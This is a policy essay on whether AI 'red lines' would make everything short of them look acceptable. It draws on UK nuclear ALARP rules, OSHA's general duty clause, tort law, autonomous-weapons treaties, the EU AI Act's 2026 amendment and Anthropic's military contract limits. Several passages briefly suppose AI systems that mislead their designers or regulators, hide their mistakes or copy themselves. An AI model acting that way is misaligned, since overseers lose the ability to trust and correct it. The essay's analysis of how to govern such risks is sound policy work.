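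In the nuclear industry, the main complaint is that the duty demands too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government-appointed panel led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded in November 2025 that ALARP "sometimes functions as a ratchet", requiring ever lower doses of radiation for negligible benefit. It blamed a culture of caution among companies as well as regulators. In its interim report, however, the Taskforce had found the system generally effective in securing safety. In a 2024 survey by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which received 150 responses, 72% of stakeholders agreed that it acted proportionately.

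The Taskforce wanted to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". As the law firm Burges Salmon points out, a Supreme Court judge had called the existing test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), UK ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to maintain the level of protection. If a company could instead refuse any measure whose cost exceeded its benefit, the most it would have to spend on the chemical plant would fall from £82,000 to £8,200.

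Inspectors may also stop enforcing the duty at very low doses. In July, ONR (2026) proposed "regulatory focus levels", below which its inspectors should not seek further improvements. For people living near a nuclear site, the level would be 0.1 millisieverts a year, five times the previous objective but a tenth of the legal limit. ONR says these levels are not targets for companies, whose legal duty would continue below them. But companies have less reason to make further improvements if they know inspectors won't ask for them.

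At such doses the loss may be small, because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. But Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), argue that the reforms rest on assumption and downplay safety risks. The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers expect that some risks which would now stop a licence application may become acceptable. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that some of the government's promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late.

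### The American general duty clause

American workplace law also imposes a duty on employers that applies even when exposures are below its outdated chemical limits. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires every employer to keep the workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause lets OSHA act against hazards it has never written a rule for.

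In February 2010 a killer whale called Tilikum killed a trainer, Dawn Brancheau, at SeaWorld in Orlando. No OSHA standard covered work with whales, but the agency penalised SeaWorld under the general duty clause, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2014. The fine for the violation was $7,000, and SeaWorld had to keep its trainers behind barriers or at a safe distance during shows.

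OSHA has to prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. This is nearly the reverse of the British rule, under which the employer must justify doing less. Proving all this can be hard even after a death. A roofing worker in Ohio collapsed in the heat in 2012 and later died. In 2019 the federal commission that reviews OSHA's decisions threw out the agency's citation against the employer, partly because OSHA had not proved that the conditions amounted to a hazard. OSHA had no heat standard to rely on and did not propose one until 2024.

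The clause is weakest just below an existing limit. An employer that meets a specific OSHA standard normally satisfies the general duty for the hazard that standard addresses. In 1987, a federal appeals court made an exception for employers who know that a standard does not protect their workers. OSHA could therefore pursue the workshop with 400 parts per million of n-hexane if it could show that the owner knew this level was seriously harming people.

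That exception gives employers a reason not to test their workers' nerve function, because an owner who did would be in a worse legal position than one who did not. Unless it also required testing, an AI law with the same exception would put a developer that studied deception in its own models at a disadvantage to one that ran no tests.

The agency cannot make up for these weaknesses with frequent inspections or large fines. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, estimated in 2025 that federal OSHA would need more than 180 years to inspect every workplace under its authority once. The maximum fine for a serious violation that year was $16,550. In July 2025 OSHA also proposed narrowing the clause to exclude dangers that are inseparable from some sports and entertainment, as Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, had urged in his dissent in the SeaWorld case.

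### Obeying a statute and taking reasonable care

Injured people can sue to enforce a duty of care even when a company has stayed within the legal limit. In most American states, a company that breaks a safety statute is negligent for that reason alone if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened. But obeying the statute is only some evidence of reasonable care, and a jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more.

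In a well-known example, a Ford Pinto stalled on a Californian motorway in 1972 and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Federal rules at the time required fuel systems to be tested only in frontal crashes, so no federal limit covered the danger. A jury still held Ford liable, and after an appeal the company owed $3.5 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. A federal rear-impact test for new cars took effect only with the 1977 models.

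A company that expects such lawsuits has a reason to stay well below a legal limit, as the example with full liability showed. But this reason disappears where the law makes compliance a defence, and the exceptions to the tort rule are substantial:

- A court may accept a statutory minimum as sufficient when the accident happened in just the ordinary conditions the statute was written for.
- Some states presume that a product is not defective if it met the relevant government standards. In Texas, an injured person can overcome the presumption by showing that the federal standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the regulator.
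- Michigan went further in 1995 and barred most lawsuits over drugs that federal regulators had approved. It repealed the law only in 2023, so its residents generally could not sue over the painkiller Vioxx, which the manufacturer withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.
- Federal law can override state lawsuits altogether, as it did for Charles Riegel's catheter.

Even a clause that expressly preserves lawsuits may not protect them. Congress wrote into its car safety law that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability. Alexis Geier, badly hurt in a 1992 crash, sued Honda because her 1987 car had no driver's airbag. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked the claim by five votes to four. It reasoned that regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and that a lawsuit requiring airbags would defeat that choice.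 In 2011 the Court allowed a similar claim over a missing shoulder belt, because regulators had not considered the choice of belts important to their policy.

Lawsuits have other limits. They come after the injury, and somebody has to trace the harm to one company and afford to sue it. That is possible when a car catches fire but much harder when many AI products together make people lonelier or less well informed.

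### Banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The treaty would ban those that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow the rest but limit their targets, how long and over what area they operate, and the situations in which armed forces use them. Humans would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

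Some drones circle until they detect an air-defence radar and then attack it. The ban would not cover such a drone if its behaviour was predictable. Under the second tier, a commander might still send it over open country for half an hour with an operator ready to recall it, but could not leave it over a city for a week. A treaty containing only the ban would not distinguish between these two missions, although the general law of war would still apply to both.

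In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. States will miss that date, since the Geneva conference in November did not open treaty negotiations. Further talks will need consensus, so any one government can block the result. The drafts that diplomats discussed in Geneva combined prohibitions with rules for other weapons, but the prohibitions mainly concerned weapons that no army could use lawfully anyway. Most of such a treaty's practical effect would therefore come from the rules for the other weapons, which also leave governments the most room for interpretation.

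No one yet knows how a two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons would work in practice, but states have tried the same design on landmines. A 1996 protocol banned anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find. It let armies keep using other anti-personnel mines if they fenced, marked and monitored the minefield or used mines that destroy themselves. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all joined. Campaigners thought the rules were too complicated and too permissive, and in 1997 other governments agreed to ban anti-personnel mines completely. More than 160 states eventually joined the complete ban, but none of those five did.

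The protocol thus kept the largest armies inside a set of rules but let them go on laying mines. It created no inspectorate, and Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. States can also leave the complete ban, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did in 2025 and 2026. Autonomous weapons would be harder to check than mines. An outsider can see whether a minefield has a fence, but may not be able to tell from a wrecked drone whether a person or software chose the target. Unless a treaty gave outsiders access to software and mission records, each army would largely judge its own compliance with the second tier.

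### Features to look for in a prohibition

These laws suggest five things to check in any proposed prohibition, including one on AI:

1. Conduct short of the line is still subject to legal duties, and a named authority or injured people can enforce them.
2. The duty to reduce risk continues below the line, and whoever creates the risk has to justify stopping.
3. Compliance with the prohibition is not a defence to other claims, and the text rules out reading its omissions as permissions.
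4. Independent inspectors can see the evidence and act on risks on either side of the line. In nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, as Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, companies have to demonstrate safety, and outside inspectors keep checking.
5. The text sets dates for reviewing both the line and the duties below it, with a workable procedure for tightening them.

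## What AI red-line proposals require of conduct short of the line

Campaigners for red lines answer the worry that a short list of bans would become the most anyone does by describing the list as a minimum on which governments would build other rules. This answer is strongest if proposals also include five features: duties below the line, a continuing duty to reduce risk, no safe harbour, independent checking and scheduled review. The campaign's texts are strong on independent checking and weak on most of the rest. The EU AI Act has most of the five features, but in 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties that apply below its bans.

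### The proponents' reply

The Global Call for AI Red Lines defends red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, because even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders. Governments that cannot agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions are unlikely to agree on a general duty of care. A country that wants stricter rules can still adopt them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, written by the call's organisers, describes red lines as "not a complete solution" but a "crucial minimum baseline" against a race to the bottom.

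If one company spends six months making sure that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and its competitor doesn't, the careful company loses half a year of sales. A common rule would require both to do the work, so the careful company would no longer lose its market by doing it. It might then be able to take more care over other risks.

Enforcing even a short list would also require institutions that governments could use for other purposes. To enforce a ban on AI that helps build weapons, regulators would have to find out what new models can do. The Global Call's organisers expect national regulators to license advanced systems and audit their safety, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance. They hope this will lay the groundwork for shared technical standards, incident reporting and emergency planning. A legislature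 can expand the job of existing inspectors more easily than it can create a new inspectorate.

Some of the campaign's language still gives reason to worry that red lines will make everything short of them look acceptable. If red lines are the lowest common denominator, the least willing government largely decides what they contain. The Global Call also presents them as a way to prevent severe risks "while allowing safe innovation to continue", which comes close to calling everything short of a line safe. The organisers hope that enforced red lines will give the public the trust it needs to adopt AI, but complying with a few bans justifies only a little of that trust.

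### What the campaign texts ask for

The Global Call proposes that any future treaty rest on a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee implementation. All three concern only the prohibitions. If the list did not mention models that hide their mistakes, a developer of such a model could pass every inspection. Apart from its proposals on AI for children, the campaign relies mainly on national licensing to create wider duties, and their reach would depend on what grounds a regulator had for refusing a licence.

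In their IDAIS statement, the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 call for governments to register all models and training runs above a set level of computing power or ability, whether or not they are near a red line. Countries would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met the common standard. The scientists also want AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would affect work on many risks that no red line covers. They call their list non-exhaustive and promise to add to it at later meetings, but set no date.

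"Deception", one of their five red lines, is narrower than its title suggests. It requires that no AI system be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other four. A model that misled them about something else, such as the quality of its medical advice, would not break this rule.

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines in London at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants proposed continuous monitoring of AI systems with many users, including automatic incident reports and periodic "health checks" by outsiders. Such monitoring could detect some harm that builds up without any single act crossing a line. There was also strong agreement that evaluators independent of the industry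 should test models before release. Many participants warned that red lines could become "purely symbolic" without technical means of verification. The proposals had support but not full consensus.

The participants also discussed a market for oversight, in which governments would set acceptable levels of risk and licensed private certifiers would test models against them. Models that passed would receive a "gold standard" seal. Companies might then compete on safety, but they could also show the seal to customers and courts. The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill for a similar scheme, would have given certified developers a defence, or safe harbour, in some injury lawsuits.

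None of these four texts would require developers in general to keep reducing a risk that is already within the red lines, and none rules out compliance as a defence to other claims. This is weak evidence about what the campaigners want, because they were writing appeals to governments, where a clause on legal defences would look odd. But such a clause would matter a great deal in a treaty, and diplomats working only from these texts would have to write it themselves.

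### Official and company texts

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to assess risks throughout a model's life and keep them within thresholds that each company sets for itself. If they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy the model. They need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". These promises cover much conduct that no red line prohibits, but a company that sets a lenient threshold and stays below it has largely done what it promised.

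The campaign's organisers describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention as including a moratorium on AI that is incompatible with human rights, but Article 16 only requires each party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on certain uses. It also requires parties to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention preserves rights under other laws and lets parties give people a "wider measure of protection" than it requires. Each party must have an independent oversight mechanism and report regularly to the others. The convention's main weakness is its scope, because parties need not apply it to national security and may choose whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or address the risks by other measures.

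Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 are voluntary. The Paris declaration of November, or Paris Call, contains no prohibitions and only vaguely promises wider measures. The White House accord of September consists of commitments companies made with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Outside auditors could be a real advance if they are allowed to examine any risk and publish their findings.

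| Text | Duties below the line | Continuing duty to reduce risk | No safe harbour | Independent checking | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Mainly for children's AI: "continuous post-deployment monitoring" | No | Not addressed | Yes, of the red lines: "independent body" | No |
| *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* | Later: "groundwork for broader international cooperation" | No | Not addressed | Regulators would require proof from developers | No |
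| IDAIS | "domestic registration" of large models | No | Not addressed | "international audit" of national rules | Promises additions, with no date |
| The Future Society | "Mandatory Post-Deployment Monitoring" | No general duty | Not addressed | "third-party" tests before release | Continuous discussion, with no date |
| Seoul commitments | Risk assessment throughout a model's life | Only down to the company's own threshold | Not addressed | "as appropriate" | Left to each company |
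| Council of Europe convention | Measures to identify and reduce risks | General duty on states | Yes: "wider measure of protection" | Each state's own mechanism | Regular reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | High-risk systems: "as far as technically feasible" | Partly | Partly; many companies assess themselves | Yearly, for the bans |

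The campaign texts set clear prohibitions but few duties for conduct that falls short of them. The convention imposes a general duty, with no prohibitions of its own. The EU text is the only one that combines a list of bans with a broad set of duties in one binding law, so it is the best available test of the proponents' reply.

### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks, and the Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

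Under the Act, an employer may not use software to infer staff's emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use such software on customers, but it counts as high-risk, so its maker has to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The shop also has to tell customers about it. By contrast, the Act places almost no requirements on a program that sorts holiday photographs by date.

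The high-risk duties resemble the British duty to keep reducing risk below the legal limit. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and design the system to eliminate or reduce identified risks "as far as technically feasible". This sounds stricter than the British test because it doesn't mention cost. But the provider may stop when the remaining risk is "acceptable", and for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers assess their own compliance. Of those uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve outside assessment bodies.

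Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heavier above the training-compute threshold. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the code of practice agree not to proceed when a risk is unacceptable. Companies may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that they comply. Makers of high-risk systems can get such a presumption by following official technical standards. Because authorities can rebut that presumption and Article 5(8) keeps other EU prohibitions in force, the Act creates nothing as broad as the immunity that American medical-device makers won in *Riegel*.

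On paper, the EU largely did what proponents of red lines say they want. It adopted the bans and the duties at the same time, but set different dates for them to take effect.

### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act as part of a package to simplify digital law. It wanted the high-risk duties to start once technical standards and other support were ready. The final law set fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

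| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Two new prohibitions | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

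The new prohibitions cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, videos or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Before the amendment, the European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened investigations into sexualised deepfakes. The Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the bans took effect on 2 December.

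Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), both bans combine an absolute rule with a duty of care. Nobody may sell a system intended to produce the prohibited material. Selling a general image generator is illegal only if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. People and organisations who use AI break the bans only if they use it for the purpose of producing such material.

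Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of producing it. Developers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. The legal standard should therefore rise as safeguards improve, without new legislation. The rule for general image generators places a continuing duty inside a prohibition, though it is not strictly a red line, since good enough protections make the system lawful. Drafters of other bans could include a similar duty. For example, a rule on self-replication could forbid systems designed to copy themselves and require strong safeguards in any system that might foreseeably do so.

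The amendment also relaxed several rules:

- Providers and users of AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it sufficiently. They have to take measures to support that understanding.
- A narrower definition of "safety component" takes some systems out of the high-risk tier, for instance if they only improve performance or convenience and their failure would endanger nobody.
- The full set of high-risk duties no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.
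- Companies whose generators of synthetic content were already on sale before August 2026 got until 2 December to start marking the output as artificial.

Supervision became stronger in other respects. The Commission's AI Office gained powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists exceptions that stay with national authorities, including AI used by courts, police and financial institutions.

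The lawmakers said they delayed the high-risk duties because the technical standards explaining how to meet them were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what the duties required, at a cost the lawmakers considered unjustified. The lawmakers also said the changes as a whole would not reduce the protection the Act was meant to provide.

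### Two readings of the delay

Lawyers who advise companies have stressed how much of the Act survived. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns against seeing the amendment as a broad pause in regulation. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) says companies have more time to prepare for the high-risk duties but not materially less work. An unofficial guide to the Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds that nothing already in force was rolled back. That is slightly too generous, because the amendment relaxed a duty on staff understanding that had applied since February 2025. But the duties on general-purpose models continued, so the developers who most concern the red-lines campaign got no comparable delay.

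Someone worried about red lines can read the same dates differently. The EU kept every ban, added two more, and postponed most of the duties that apply to dangerous but permitted systems. The gap between the first bans and the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring has grown from a planned 18 months to 34. During that time, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can truthfully say it complies with every part of the Act in force, even though the main rules for its product do not yet apply.

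The delay will also have effects after 2027. A high-risk system that first reaches the market before the duties start can generally stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A company that launches its hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years. It would have a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns, including some that might make the product safer.

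The evidence does not show that the bans caused the delay. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, before governments began pressing for the new bans in early 2026, and late standards would have been a problem even if the Act had banned nothing. The popular ban on fake intimate images may have made the package easier to support, but the reasons given in the law do not show that it did. Existing laws on data protection and discrimination continued to apply to hiring software.

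The amendment reveals a weakness in the plan to build other rules on red lines. A ban on social scoring could take effect within months because a company can comply by not doing it. Risk-management duties need standards, trained assessors and working authorities, which take years to put in place, and the delay gives opponents more chances to ask for a postponement. A government that adopts both at once may therefore have only the bans in force for a while. An international treaty that started with red lines and left the rest for later negotiations would not even set a date for the other rules to take effect.

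### What the European bans leave out

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch examined the Act's first eight bans when they took effect, and its *As of February 2025* (2025) describes several as only partial. For example, the ban on inferring people's race, religion or political opinions from biometric data does not apply to law enforcement. The group also criticises the Act's exemption for national security and a gap that lets companies in the EU export banned systems to other countries, even though the EU considers those systems incompatible with its values.

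The Act prohibits the police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions, but it does not ban them from searching recorded footage for a face. For many of these searches, the police will need authorisation from a court or another authority. That requirement is one of the high-risk duties, so its start has been delayed to December 2027. Until then, people identified from recorded footage have to rely on national law and data-protection rules.

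Because of these gaps, compliance with the bans is a poor measure of how safe a system is. But the gaps do not show that the bans made retrospective face recognition or exports more acceptable than before. Governments wanted the national security exemption for its own sake, and without the Act companies could also have sold the banned systems within the EU.

### Prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions

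*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the widest survey of national rules, covers the EU and 19 countries that host no developer of the most advanced AI. It excludes the United States, China and everything to do with defence. Its researchers read laws, bills, strategies and official guidance up to 30 July 2026 and found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI. One author belongs to The Future Society, which helps to run the Global Call, so the survey is not the work of opponents of red lines.

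| Target of the prohibition | Number | In binding law | Names a means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use of AI | 90 | About half | About half |
| A capability of the system | 24 | A fifth | Two fifths |
| A harmful outcome | 13 | Not given separately | Not given separately |

These shares imply that about 50 of the 114 prohibitions on uses and capabilities are binding. Of all 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify any way to notice a breach. More than half of the rest rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself, and only 14% of the rest, or roughly eight prohibitions, name an outside monitor.

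Absolute bans are less likely than conditional ones to specify a means of detection, and 27 of 39 specify none. They are often in criminal laws, where the police wait for a complaint, or in ethics charters that nobody enforces. Conditional bans tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors. In the EU, 90% of the prohibitions are conditional. Campaigners want red lines to be absolute, but governments have so far been least likely to back absolute bans with monitoring.

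The prohibitions also rarely address the dangers that campaigners consider most serious. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, none concerns offensive hacking, and none defines a level of AI ability at which it takes effect. The researchers conclude that diplomats would have little national practice to build on in these areas. This supports proponents' argument that a new agreement is needed, but also suggests that reaching one would take a lot of work.

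If bans displaced broader duties, countries with many prohibitions might have fewer rules on risk assessment, testing and incident reporting. Peru and Switzerland fit this pattern, with prohibitions but no rules in the other three areas. The United Arab Emirates has many prohibitions and no duty to report serious incidents. But the EU and Brazil have many prohibitions and also more than one provision in each of the other areas. Nigeria has draft rules on risk assessment and testing but no prohibitions. The comparison cannot show whether bans displace broader duties, because governments interested in AI probably write more rules of every kind.

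The survey gives only limited support to the hope that institutions built for red lines would grow into wider oversight. Eleven jurisdictions have created a body to evaluate AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on its findings. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation, of which six are in binding law and 90 allow or require self-assessment. Governments have often set up AI testing without giving the testers any authority. They could correct this now, without waiting for a treaty, by connecting their existing evaluation bodies to their existing bans.

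### Anthropic's two restrictions

A company can also write a short list of prohibitions into a contract. Anthropic's agreement with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) was worth up to $200 million and included two limits, on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. After Anthropic refused to remove the limits, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

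The two restrictions allowed a wide range of military work. In a public statement during the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government already used the company's models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other tasks. The restriction on surveillance did not cover people abroad. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons largely because he considered current AI too unreliable, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The restriction on these weapons was therefore closer to a capability threshold than to a permanent red line.

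Other duties, including those under the law of war, still applied to the permitted work, but they did not come from the company's list. Outsiders had little chance of checking how the department used the models, since much of the work was classified. If Anthropic or the department had cited compliance with the two restrictions as proof that AI-assisted targeting was safe, it would have been very weak evidence.

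The sequence of events does not support the claim that the restrictions made the rest of the work acceptable. Anthropic had chosen to sell to the armed forces, and the restrictions were exceptions to a permission it was already willing to give. The department's alternative was a contract without the restrictions. In this negotiation, at least, nobody proposed a general duty of care that the short list of restrictions could have replaced.

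The restrictions did influence what people asked of other companies. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their firms to uphold the same limits. Proponents hope that one company's minimum will become a demand on its competitors, as it did here. But this also gives the worry some support, since a firm that adopted those two limits could claim to have met the demand while accepting every other kind of military work.
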